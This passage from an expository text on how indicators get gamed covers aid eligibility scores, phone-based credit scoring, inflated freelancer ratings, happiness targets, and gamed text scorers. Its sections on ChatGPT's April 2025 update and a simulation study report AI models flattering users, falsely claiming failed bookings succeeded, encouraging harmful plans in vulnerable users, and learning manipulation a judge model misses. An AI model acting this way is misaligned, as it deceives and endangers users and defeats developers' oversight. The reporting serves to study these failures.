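By a rough estimate in the same paper, about three million people had their scores lowered, a third as many as should have qualified. If everyone who should have qualified did so, one in four people below the cutoff was there because of manipulation. Not all of them were well off. In the 1993 survey, people in families at the cutoff lived on about $49 a month each, adjusted for prices, and those in families scoring 25 or less lived on about $36. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that manipulation may have done some good where it reached people in real need, though this would also mean the score identified the poor badly.

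The Colombian case complicates the idea that possessions are hard to fake. A family cannot easily hide brick walls from an interviewer in their home, but a clerk can change the recorded wall material with a few keystrokes. The difficulty of faking depends on who can alter the record, and faking became easier for officials when they received the formula. Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating the second census.

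### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

If a government treats owning a television as evidence that a family isn't poor, the family may own fewer televisions or only report fewer. When England and Scotland taxed windows in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people boarded up their windows, which left their homes darker. Banerjee and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a modern proxy-means test changes what families own or only what they report.

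In 2015 Indonesia's government interviewed 25 million households to decide who should get aid. At the researchers' request, it randomly varied two of the questions across the country's 34 provinces. One asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms. The other, randomized separately, asked about either active SIM cards or modern toilets. The government held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the census would determine who got benefits, but it kept the formula secret. It never used the added questions to select anyone, though households could not have known that.

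About six months later, a national survey asked some 300,000 households about all four items. Households in provinces where the census had included the television question were 15 per cent less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. Since about 11 per cent of Indonesian households reported owning one, this is a fall of between one and two percentage points.

Sales data from retailers covering 85 to 90 per cent of the market showed no such fall. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that at least 96 per cent of the drop in reported ownership came from changed answers. Families kept buying televisions but stopped reporting them. The number of active SIM cards did not detectably change either, though that estimate is less precise. Families have a reason to keep a television they can watch every evening, and they can easily hide it under a cloth when a stranger arrives. Reported ownership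 is a self-report, even if ownership is a matter of fact.

The survey in which people hid their televisions had no connection with benefits, and the agencies that select beneficiaries could not see identifiable answers from it. People may have worried that the government would use it anyway, and so pressure on the census distorted a measure that researchers would have trusted. An audit measure works only if respondents believe that their answers will bring no reward, and officials use this survey to calculate the national poverty rate.

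The effect was limited, since reports of rooms, toilets and SIM cards did not change and the difference in reported televisions had disappeared by March 2017. The experiment did not measure how many people lied in the census itself, where they had most to gain. The formula was secret and included 34 kinds of housing characteristics and possessions, so each family could only guess how much a television would count against it. The Colombian officials knew exactly how much each answer counted, and the damage there was much greater. But they could also change thousands of records at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy.

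### Paying Kenyans to reveal what is easy to fake

Neither study provides a faking cost that a designer could put into a formula. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight set out to measure one in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Their setting was digital credit, in which an app records how people use their phones and uses that record to predict whether they will repay a loan. More than a quarter of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time, and borrowers elsewhere had learned to change their phone use to raise their credit limits.

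The researchers built an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use, and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money themselves, so the app offered weekly cash rewards instead. The experiment had three stages.

In the first stage, participants used their phones as they liked. A survey had already recorded their income and other characteristics, so the researchers could see which behaviours predicted these characteristics. An ordinary scoring rule would use these data.

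The second stage measured how hard each behaviour was to fake. Each week, the app randomly assigned each participant a behaviour and a payment, for instance 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent. Some participants lost money for a behaviour instead. Because the payments were random, systematic differences in behaviour between people with different payments showed how strongly they responded. Paying one cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, while paying one cent for each person called during working hours led to only 0.5 more people called.

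Björkegren and colleagues analysed these responses with the same formula as the fitness model, d = (b/c)g, where b is now the payment for each unit of a behaviour and d is how much a person changes it. The researchers set b and observed d, so they could estimate the faking cost c of each behaviour and how much gaming ability g varied between people. They estimated c at 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.59 for outgoing calls, so a call was about 17 times as hard to manipulate as a text. More complex quantities, such as how much the length of someone's calls varied, were harder to manipulate than simple averages. Gaming ability also varied between people, which the model requires for gaming to destroy information. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

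The costs were then used to fit the rule. An ordinary regression finds the weights that best reproduce the right payments from people's behaviour in the unpaid weeks. The robust method first predicts how people would behave under each candidate set of weights, then calculates the error. If a candidate rule deducts half a cent per text and the cost is 0.035, someone of average gaming ability would send about 14 fewer texts a week, and someone with twice that ability about 29 fewer. The program subtracts these texts from the records, calculates what the rule would then pay each person, and compares that with the right payment. It tries other weights until the error is as small as possible. In symbols, the ordinary method minimises the sum of (y − a − bx)² over all participants, where y is the right payment, a is a constant, b is the weight and x is the natural behaviour. The robust method minimises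 the sum of (y − a − b(x + (b/c)g))², where c is the cost and g is gaming ability. With several behaviours, b, c and x each become a list, but the calculation is the same.

Both methods could use up to three behaviours. To identify high earners, the ordinary rule rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and penalised outgoing texts. The robust rule kept 87 per cent of the ordinary rule's weight on outgoing calls but only 27 per cent of its weight on outgoing texts. It also replaced incoming texts, which were almost as easy to manipulate as outgoing ones, with evening texts, which were somewhat harder.

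### The two rules with and without incentives

In the third stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whom it classified as, for example, high earners. The classification rule and whether the participant saw it were both chosen at random. Participants who saw the rule also got a calculator that showed how much the app would pay them if they called or texted more or less.

The figures below are typical errors, in dollars, in a weekly payment that averaged about $3. The last two columns combine three targets: income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

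| | Income, ordinary rule | Income, robust rule | All targets, ordinary rule | All targets, robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Incentive, rule secret | 3.24 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Incentive, rule disclosed | 3.87 | 3.66 | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Without incentives, the ordinary rule performed as well as the robust one for income and slightly better over all targets, so a low-stakes validation would have favoured it. Once participants could see the rule that determined their pay, the robust rule's error was 13 per cent smaller over all targets. Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 per cent, while moving from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one raised error by only 8 per cent. A regulator who wants lenders to publish their rules could cite the 8 per cent figure in response to claims that disclosure would ruin them.

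These results come from small groups. For income, the comparison under disclosure uses 91 weekly records for the ordinary rule and 74 for the robust one. If errors are roughly normal and the weeks independent, the $0.21 difference is only about half its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The $0.62 difference over all targets is about twice its standard error, which is better evidence but not overwhelming. The model overestimated the error of the disclosed ordinary rule for income, predicting $4.66 when the actual error was $3.87, but underestimated the errors over all targets.

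When participants had to guess the rule from an instruction to use their phones like a high earner, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts. The rule rewarded the opposite, although the response was too noisy to be sure of. Secrecy protects a phone score better than a personality questionnaire because few people know how high earners text, whereas most applicants can tell that an employer prefers conscientious people.

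A rule that resists manipulation can still be inaccurate. In the unpaid weeks, phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income. Paying everyone the same average amount would have given an error of about $3.58, hardly worse than the $3.55 under either rule. The experiment is good evidence that designers can measure how hard behaviours are to fake and use those measurements, but not that this app could identify poor people.

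Lenders commonly keep the rule secret instead, and refit it when it stops working. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues built to show how this can fail, the ordinary rule had an average squared error of 3,961 once people responded to it, while the robust rule had an error of 1.9. Refitting on all the data so far reduced the error to 626 after one round and 8 after two, but took about a thousand rounds to come close to the robust rule. Refitting on only the latest data never settled, because the weight on the easily faked behaviour kept swinging between high and low.

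### Limits of measured faking costs

The Kenyan method began with a shortlist because testing more than a thousand behaviours was impractical. The researchers chose behaviours that had predicted well without incentives and added similar ones that might be harder or easier to manipulate. They point out that this works badly if the best predictors are also the easiest to fake. A behaviour that predicts moderately well but is very hard to fake might never be tested.

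Costs also change as people learn. A participant who can earn a few shillings by texting for a week will type the texts, but a borrower whose credit depends on texting for years may install a program to send them. The researchers tried to anticipate this by asking focus groups for the best tricks and teaching those tricks to all participants at the start, but this finds only tricks that someone has already thought of. In the simulation, doubling the true costs and ignoring links between behaviours raised the robust rule's error from 1.9 to 10.8. This was still far below the ordinary rule's error, and two rounds of refitting reduced it to 2.5. Rough cost estimates are therefore useful, provided that someone keeps checking them.

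Researchers may be able to estimate manipulation costs roughly without an experiment. When 177 people, including researchers, staff of the Nairobi laboratory and online workers in the United States, predicted how Kenyans would respond to the payments, the costs implied by their guesses correlated at 0.75 with the measured ones. Costs estimated from hypothetical questions varied less between behaviors. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a revised version of the work, reports that outgoing calls were only 1.4 times as costly to manipulate as outgoing texts according to the survey answers, compared with 14 times in the revised experimental estimates. The model still predicted that a disclosed income rule based on the survey costs would achieve about four fifths of the improvement expected from the experimental ones. For intelligence, it predicted almost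 no benefit from either. These figures are forecasts, because nobody has paid participants according to these survey-based rules.

A rule can also harm people by changing their behaviour. The income rule in Nairobi rewarded participants for sending fewer texts, and a family that gives up a phone, a cow or a toilet to stay eligible for aid is worse off even if the score remains accurate. The Indonesian results suggest that this is uncommon when the formula is secret and lying is easy. If a government made lying harder, for instance by checking sales records, more families might avoid buying such things. The robust method allows a designer to consider the burden of people's adjustments as well as the error in the payments, but a lender interested only in its profits has no reason to do so.

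Indicators that are hard to change are also slow to show a sudden loss of income. Colombia's score was meant to capture long-term living conditions, so it gave weight to housing and education. A bricklayer who lost his job in the 1999 recession still had the same house and education. The score did include income, which would have fallen, but an interviewer cannot check income by looking around the house. The answers that change fastest when a family falls on hard times are often the easiest to invent. If a designer keeps only the indicators that are hardest to change, the programme will also refuse aid to a widow who has no income but lives in the solid house her husband left her.

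## Satisfaction measured by one question, from online work to chatbots

A family that hides its television changes an answer about itself. Customer ratings come from someone who doesn't gain from a high score, but whoever is being rated can still influence that person. A freelancer can plead with a client for five stars, and a chatbot can flatter the user who is about to judge it, without falsifying anything.

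Many ratings consist of a single question, answered with a row of stars, a thumb up or down, or a score from one to ten for one's life. One question takes seconds to answer and costs little to ask. According to Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, the World Values Survey had asked its life satisfaction question in 80 countries with over 80 per cent of the world's population. Such questions also do well in validation studies when the stakes are low. People who report being happy smile more in company, sleep better and are less likely to commit suicide, and their friends and spouses also rate them as happy. Their answers are moderately stable but shift when their circumstances change. Mood and question order also affect the answers, though this matters less to a researcher studying the causes of happiness than to someone comparing two individuals.

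A single answer can't be checked against others. In a twenty-item questionnaire, someone who claims never to be late but also admits to missing deadlines has given inconsistent answers. With only one item, anyone who can sway the respondent controls the whole indicator.

### Five stars for almost everyone

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for tasks such as programming, graphic design and data entry. After each contract, the employer rates the worker on six aspects, including quality of work and communication, and the site combines these into a score from 1 to 5. The average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33 to 85 per cent. Ratings also rose on four other marketplaces, including a home-sharing site and a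 competing labour market.

The work may have improved, since weak freelancers may leave and a site may learn to match employers with suitable people. To separate improvement from inflation, Filippas and colleagues used the same employers' written comments as a second measure of satisfaction, one that mattered less to the workers. They trained a program on comments from an early quarter to predict the score from the words, then applied it to later comments. If employers who wrote "good work" used to give four stars, the program predicts four stars for those words in any year.

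The quarterly average of the actual scores rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the average predicted from the comments rose only to 4.25. By this estimate, lower standards account for 0.61 of the 0.90 points, or about two thirds. The share depends on the method. Training the program on a larger set of later comments gave 57 per cent, and *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the work, put it at 35 to 45 per cent or more. All of these estimates may be too low, because employers' comments can become more generous too. A simpler comparison, made without the program, also suggests that standards fell. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

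Because the scale stops at five, good and excellent workers increasingly get the same score. Filippas and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores was unrelated to which worker the employer was rating. This share rose from 32 per cent in 2007 to 70 per cent in 2016. The estimate assumes that workers' true abilities differed as much in 2016 as in 2007, which nobody can check directly.

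### What employers said in private

The site also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. It first asked whether they would hire the same person again for a similar project. About 15 per cent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4 per cent gave three stars or less in public during the same period. Of the employers who said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28 per cent publicly gave four stars or more. Hardly any employers gave good feedback in private and a low rating in public. From June 2014 the site instead asked how likely the employer was to recommend the worker, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the private scores fell, while the public scores for the same contracts rose slightly.

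Employers had no need to fear a bad rating in return, because the site revealed both sides' ratings at the same time. They may have feared complaints from workers, or they may not have wanted to harm someone's livelihood. A change in March 2015 helps to distinguish these motives. The site began to publish each worker's average private score, but updated it only after five new ratings, so workers could not tell which employer had given which score. Employers who feared only complaints could have kept their private scores candid, but the scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little.

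The effect was small. Scores rose by 0.13 points more than the comments would predict, about 8 per cent of a standard deviation of the gap between actual and predicted scores. In a more detailed analysis, this consists of an immediate rise of about 0.07 points and a further 0.01 points each month. Filippas and colleagues think guilt explains much of it, but they also mention that workers may have started telling employers that the private scores now counted. Either way, employers became less candid once their answers had consequences for the workers, even though the employers remained practically anonymous.

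The paper's mathematical model describes an employer who has received bad work. Telling the truth gives this employer a benefit b, such as the satisfaction of being honest. It also has a downside, cΔw, where Δw is the pay a worker loses through a bad rating and c is the share of that loss the employer feels, through guilt or complaints. The employer lies if cΔw is at least b.

Suppose half of the workers do good work 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent of the time, and a good piece of work is worth 1. If all employers are honest, a worker with a good rating can expect to earn 0.68 and one with a bad rating 0.32, so Δw is 0.36. Employers with a high c then begin to lie, which makes good ratings less informative. If everyone lied, a good rating would be worth only 0.50, the average for all workers, and Δw would fall to 0.18.

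In this simple model, inflation reduces the penalty for a bad rating, which slows further inflation. Filippas and colleagues also describe a spiral that the model does not produce, in which a mediocre rating does more harm as perfect ones become common, so employers become even less willing to give it. An extension does make bad ratings more damaging as inflation proceeds. It assumes that employers always report dreadful work, so a bad rating increasingly signals such work. Both versions imply that ratings should inflate less when the rater feels none of the harm. This fits Amazon product reviews, whose average rating tends to fall over time.

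### Happiness as a goal of government

A national happiness survey has millions of potential respondents, and they are not rating a worker they might feel sorry for, but their answers would have stakes if governments promised to raise the result. Bhutan declared in the 1970s that it wanted to maximise Gross National Happiness, and the United Kingdom and Australia have committed to producing national measures of well-being. Frey and Stutzer support measuring national happiness but oppose making the total a target, partly because they expect both governments and respondents to distort it.

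Governments have manipulated other statistics to please voters or meet treaty requirements. Some lowered the unemployment rate by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. Greece, Italy and other countries used accounting tricks to meet the deficit and debt limits for joining the European Monetary Union. Governments could also manipulate happiness statistics, because researchers measure happiness in many ways and a government could choose whichever measure made it look best.

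Respondents could misreport as well. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, imagines a scheme that distributes tax money among regions partly according to how satisfied their residents are. Residents who want more money for their region would then have a reason to say they are miserable, and doing so has almost no downside for them. Stutzer knows of no way to measure well-being that would give people an incentive to answer honestly. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that nobody can trust a national happiness index once it has become a policy goal.

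That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Frey and Stutzer's examples of manipulation come from economic statistics, and a respondent's incentive to lie may be weaker than they suggest. If a survey interviews 1,000 people in a region, one person who answers 4 instead of 8 lowers the average by only 0.004 points. Nobody gains noticeably by lying alone, so serious distortion by respondents would require a shared grievance or an organised campaign of the kind Campbell expected, although a government that controls the questionnaire can distort the results more than any single respondent can.

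The economists Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark, Christian Krekel and Richard Layard argue that well-being should be the goal of government. In a passage that Stutzer quotes, they propose judging a new regulation by its total effect on the population's happiness and comparing public projects by the well-being each produces for its cost. Stutzer agrees that reported well-being matches people's own view of their lives better than income-based measures do.

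Supporters of this approach could answer the worry about distortion by saying that it does not need a yearly national score, which a minister could push up. It can use estimates from past studies, whose participants mostly had no reason to lie. This protects the first decisions better than later ones. When participants in a pilot project learn that it will continue only if they report feeling happier, those who want it to continue have a reason to say they feel happier even if they don't.

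Governments have also manipulated economic figures, so supporters could ask whether the alternatives are any better. *Happiness and public policies* (2022) argues that material indicators such as gross national product are less open to distortion than a happiness index, and that constitutional rules could reduce the index's distortion but not eliminate it. The first claim seems plausible for figures that someone can check against invoices or tax records, because no such records exist for a mood.

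Much of the practical disagreement is about how directly the survey should determine a decision. Stutzer would use well-being questions as one of several inputs to democratic debate, and hopes that people will then continue to answer truthfully. In the second section's model, this keeps the stakes s low instead of making the indicator harder to fake.

### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The company reported that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

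In reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

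This can happen even when every signal is useful. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank response scores 8 on the main signal and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20 per cent of the total, the frank response wins by 7.2 to 6.6. At 40 per cent, the flattering response wins by 7.2 to 6.4.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements with it. It also named other changes that may have contributed, including better use of the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a likely cause, but OpenAI's account does not show how much of the sycophancy they produced.

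OpenAI's checks before the release had two weaknesses. Offline tests, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, by giving the new model to a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and their usage patterns, which have some of the same faults as clicks on a social media feed. These users seemed to like the model. But the training had already rewarded the model for earning thumbs up, so more thumbs up could not serve as an audit measure. If the model had learned to flatter people, the flattery would also improve its results in this test.

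Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the experts. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release on qualitative grounds even if the A/B results look good. It also planned to let interested users try new models earlier and comment on them. This would help if they described what bothered them, but more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings given right after a response would probably have favoured the update again.

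### Training on simulated approval

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the episode what a model learns from approval alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to study this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test situations. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The researchers turned especially good and bad ratings into thumbs up and down, retrained the model on them, and repeated the cycle. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, the kind of data that thumbs provide.

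In one set of conversations, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The users could not see the tool and tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another set, people told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to use drugs, steal or become violent, and rated it highly if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them and to offer practical advice. This behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training.

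The researchers designed these users to reward bad responses, so the experiment does not measure how many real users would do so. It does show that a model that initially behaves well can find such a weakness through random variation in its own responses.

In a further experiment, only some of the therapy users rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when these users made up just 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At that rate, someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of finding no vulnerable user among them. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

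### More questions, later questions and other raters

Asking more questions would probably not have kept the labour market's ratings accurate, because the public score already combined six ratings. An employer who doesn't want to harm a worker can give five stars on all six, just as staff could exaggerate every answer on the fitness questionnaire.

Changing the answer options may do more. In a randomised trial on an online labour market, ratings became less inflated and much more informative when the options described each level in words and most of the descriptions were positive. An employer who hesitates to give three stars may be willing to choose "good" instead of "outstanding". But the improvement may not last. Filippas and colleagues expect that raising the maximum score or adding dimensions would help only temporarily, and employers could likewise learn which of the new words hurt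 a worker's chances of getting the next job.

Happiness researchers have several longer methods. The Satisfaction With Life Scale has five questions, and the Day Reconstruction Method asks people to rate how they felt during each episode of the previous day. Frey and Stutzer consider the second method less prone to errors of memory. But someone who wants their region to look miserable can report feeling miserable at breakfast and on the bus. Ratings by a spouse would not solve this, since the spouse lives in the same region and would benefit from the same money. Brain scans are harder to fake, but their quality depends on the self-reports that researchers used to calibrate them.

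Asking for a rating later helps when people learn something in the meantime. If a chatbot lies about booking a flight, the traveller will find out at the airport, and a rating requested after the trip would penalise the lie. OpenAI's first statement about GPT-4o, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Waiting would help less in the labour market, where employers already know that the work is bad but are reluctant to say so. Rehiring would be a better sign of satisfaction, because few employers pay for bad work twice out of kindness, but many have no second project to offer.

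Even a delayed rating can come too early to reflect harm. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but real harms can also take longer to appear than any developer will wait for a rating. A smoker may enjoy the first cigarettes and not become ill for thirty years.

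Independent raters have the best record in these cases, though a short one. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong even though users' approval suggested otherwise. Experts cannot read millions of conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried an automated substitute, in which a second language model judged the conversations and removed problematic ones from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. Manipulation that the judge failed to recognise stayed in the training data, and users' approval continued to reward it. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

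A developer could instead keep the judge out of training and use it only to check finished models. Training would then not directly reward models for exploiting the judge's mistakes. But if the developer discards every model that fails and keeps trying until one passes, that model may have passed only because the judge missed something.

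## Quality and tone inferred from the wording of a text

Text-surface markers are measures that gauge quality or tone by a text's wording. A developer uses them when a language model checks a chatbot's conversations, as does a school that grades essays by computer or a fund that buys shares when a program rates an annual report as cheerful. These markers cost very little per text and often agree well with human readers, but they depend only on the wording, which the author chooses.

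### From word lists to trained classifiers

The simplest method is to count the words in a text that appear on a list, such as a list of negative words, and divide by the length of the text. Readability formulas use the lengths of words and sentences instead. The Flesch formula, from 1948, is 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word), and a higher result means an easier text. With 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, a text scores about 60. Splitting every sentence in half raises the score to about 70, even if the argument is no easier to follow.

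To train a classifier, a designer starts with texts that people have rated, and a statistical procedure finds the combination of features that best reproduces the ratings. In older classifiers, the designer chose the features, such as an essay's length or how rare its words are. Classifiers built on language models take in the whole text. Researchers use them for tasks such as rating political posts, and reward models in AI training work in much the same way.

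All of these markers can work well on texts that people wrote for human readers. A company that has had a bad year uses more negative words because it has more losses and lawsuits to report, and a student with a lot to say usually writes a longer essay. In both cases the wording depends on what readers want to learn about, which is the company's performance or the student's ideas. Changing the wording changes neither, so the markers are prone to the causal breakdown described in the first section.

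### Company reports and the list of negative words

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2020) reports that programs downloaded these filings about 360,000 times in 2003 and 165 million times in 2016, when programs made 78 per cent of all downloads.

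Many investors use programs that measure a report's tone by counting negative words. Researchers and investors long used a general-purpose list from Harvard, which counts "tax" and "liability" as negative although both are routine in accounts. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list for financial texts, which became a leading standard for such programs.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, used the new list to test whether companies write for machines. They estimated each company's machine readership from download records, treating any internet address that fetched the reports of more than 50 companies in one day as a machine. They then used both lists to compare companies with more and fewer machine readers before and after 2011.

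Companies had less bad news to report as the economy recovered from the financial crisis, so a fall in negative words after 2011 would prove little by itself. Comparing companies with many and few machine readers controls for changes that affected both groups equally, but those with many may have recovered faster. If so, they should have used fewer negative words of every kind, including those on the Harvard list. Companies that were writing for the software would avoid only the words on the new list, and only after its publication.

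The results from about 158,000 reports fit the second pattern. Until 2011, the difference between the two word counts moved in parallel at companies with many and few machine readers. Cao and colleagues found that after 2011, companies with more machine readers used fewer words from the new list but no fewer from the Harvard list. In one version of the analysis, their use of Harvard words rose slightly, which would happen if writers replaced words on the new list with synonyms that are only on the Harvard list.

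The Harvard list is an imperfect control because its many neutral accounting terms make it a less accurate measure of bad news than the new list. A real improvement in business could therefore lower the count from the new list and barely affect the count from the Harvard list. But that improvement would have had to begin at the companies with the most machine readers just when the new list came out, so it is more likely that companies adapted their wording.

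The effect was small. When the machine share of a company's downloads was one standard deviation higher, negative words made up about 0.1 percentage points less of its report, or 40 fewer words in a report of 40,000. The study did not measure how much predictive power the count lost after companies adapted. García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, found that word lists derived from share price movements predicted later movements better than the 2011 list did. Adaptation may have contributed, but the newer lists may simply be better.

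Companies also seem to have adapted to a more sophisticated marker. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that investors could train to classify whole sentences as positive or negative. When Cao and colleagues presented their work again in 2022, they reported that after BERT came out, companies whose investors were better placed to use AI had fewer sentences that BERT classified as negative. This evidence is weaker because it covers only about 6,500 reports and has no older classifier as a control.

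In the published version of the paper, Cao and colleagues report that companies adapted more if they had more to gain from a good tone (for example, because they needed outside finance) or less to lose from managing it (for example, because their risk of litigation was lower). The model in the second section predicts both effects.

Some of the changes were useful. Companies with more machine readers also formatted their tables so that programs could extract the numbers more easily, which helps investors whether the numbers are good or bad.

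More recent evidence on whether companies use AI to mislead is mixed. Bloomberg Law's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies now draft reports so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. *More Than Human*, which examined what managers said in calls with investors between 2015 and 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive but did not seem to help managers mislead anyone. Managers with stronger reasons to distort the picture used it less, perhaps because they preferred to choose their own words.

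### Essays written to fool the scorer

Automated essay scoring dates from 1966. The American testing organisation ETS has used the e-rater program since 1999, including for the GRE graduate entrance exam. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version that calculates the score from a few features chosen to be easy to understand. Les Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the best-known critic of such programs, recalls in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that advocates first justified the programs by how closely they reproduced human graders' scores.

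ETS tested whether this agreement would hold when writers tried to break it. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told writing experts in detail how e-rater worked and invited them to write GRE essays that it would score too high or too low. Two trained readers scored the same essays for comparison. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than too low. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if used alone in a high-stakes exam.

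Those experts had to write their essays themselves, but Perelman showed that a machine could do it. His BABEL Generator takes a few keywords and produces grammatical sentences that make no sense together. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* describes a demonstration in which a BABEL essay received 5.4 out of 6 from MY Access!, a writing tutor that used the same scoring technology as an entrance exam for business schools. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman also reports consistently high scores from e-rater.

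For a later test of e-rater, Perelman made the essays longer by shuffling together the sentences of two essays generated from the same keywords. According to a National Education Policy Center (NEPC) commentary, greater length, more paragraphs, and long, rare words raised the score, while meaning did not affect it and some gross grammatical errors did not lower it.

One of ETS's two answers was to detect such essays. Powers and colleagues reported in a short 2014 account that later versions of e-rater could flag essays like those the experts had written. To detect BABEL's essays, ETS researchers trained a classifier on generated nonsense and on essays that people had written in good faith. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor patented this invention in *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2023). They called such work an iterative process, in which developers build a defence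 against each new strategy as it comes to light.

The other answer was to keep a human reader. In the GRE, e-rater supplied only one of an essay's two scores. ETS's *RD Connections 21* notes that human scoring has faults too, such as raters who gradually become stricter or more lenient. It adds that exams with serious consequences normally use more than one rater and resolve large disagreements. If e-rater gives a nonsense essay a 5 and a person gives it a 1, someone will review the essay.

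Perelman objected that the BABEL detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could use his generator during an exam. He had built it to show that students could add the features that earn points to any essay themselves. A student who memorises a dozen rare words and pads a sensible but thin essay might get a 5 from the program and a 4 from a person. A nonsense detector would not flag this essay, and the two scores would be too close to attract attention. So the human reader protects mainly against crude gaming. We cannot tell from the experts' essays or BABEL's how many real candidates pad their essays this way.

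### Judges built on language models

A scorer built on a current language model uses the order and meaning of the sentences, so it should give a low score to an essay of unrelated sentences. Length also seems to matter less. But recent studies of language models as judges of other kinds of writing suggest that style can still affect their judgments.

Researchers separate style from content by presenting the same content in different forms. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in plain prose with versions of the same answers that used formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five model judges strongly favoured the formatted version, and for all five, formatting mattered more than length or the order of the answers. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs favoured formatting only slightly, so better readability doesn't fully explain the judges' preference. The fifth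 model, GPT-4o, was nearly neutral, which suggests that the bias is not inevitable.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found a similar bias when models judged scientific ideas that differed only in presentation. As a remedy, it proposes an extra program that identifies a text's stylistic features and warns the judge not to count them. This warning may help with features the program can recognise, but authors could switch to others, as they could with each new e-rater flag.

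Language proficiency and style also influence human reviewers, according to earlier evidence cited in *Style over Substance?* (2026), which tests model reviewers on scientific papers rewritten to sound more or less confident, or more or less like the work of a native English speaker. A classifier that reproduces human ratings perfectly would therefore reproduce this bias. But an author can try a hundred versions of a text on a model and submit the one with the highest score, while no human reviewer would agree to read that many.

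### Job letters after ChatGPT

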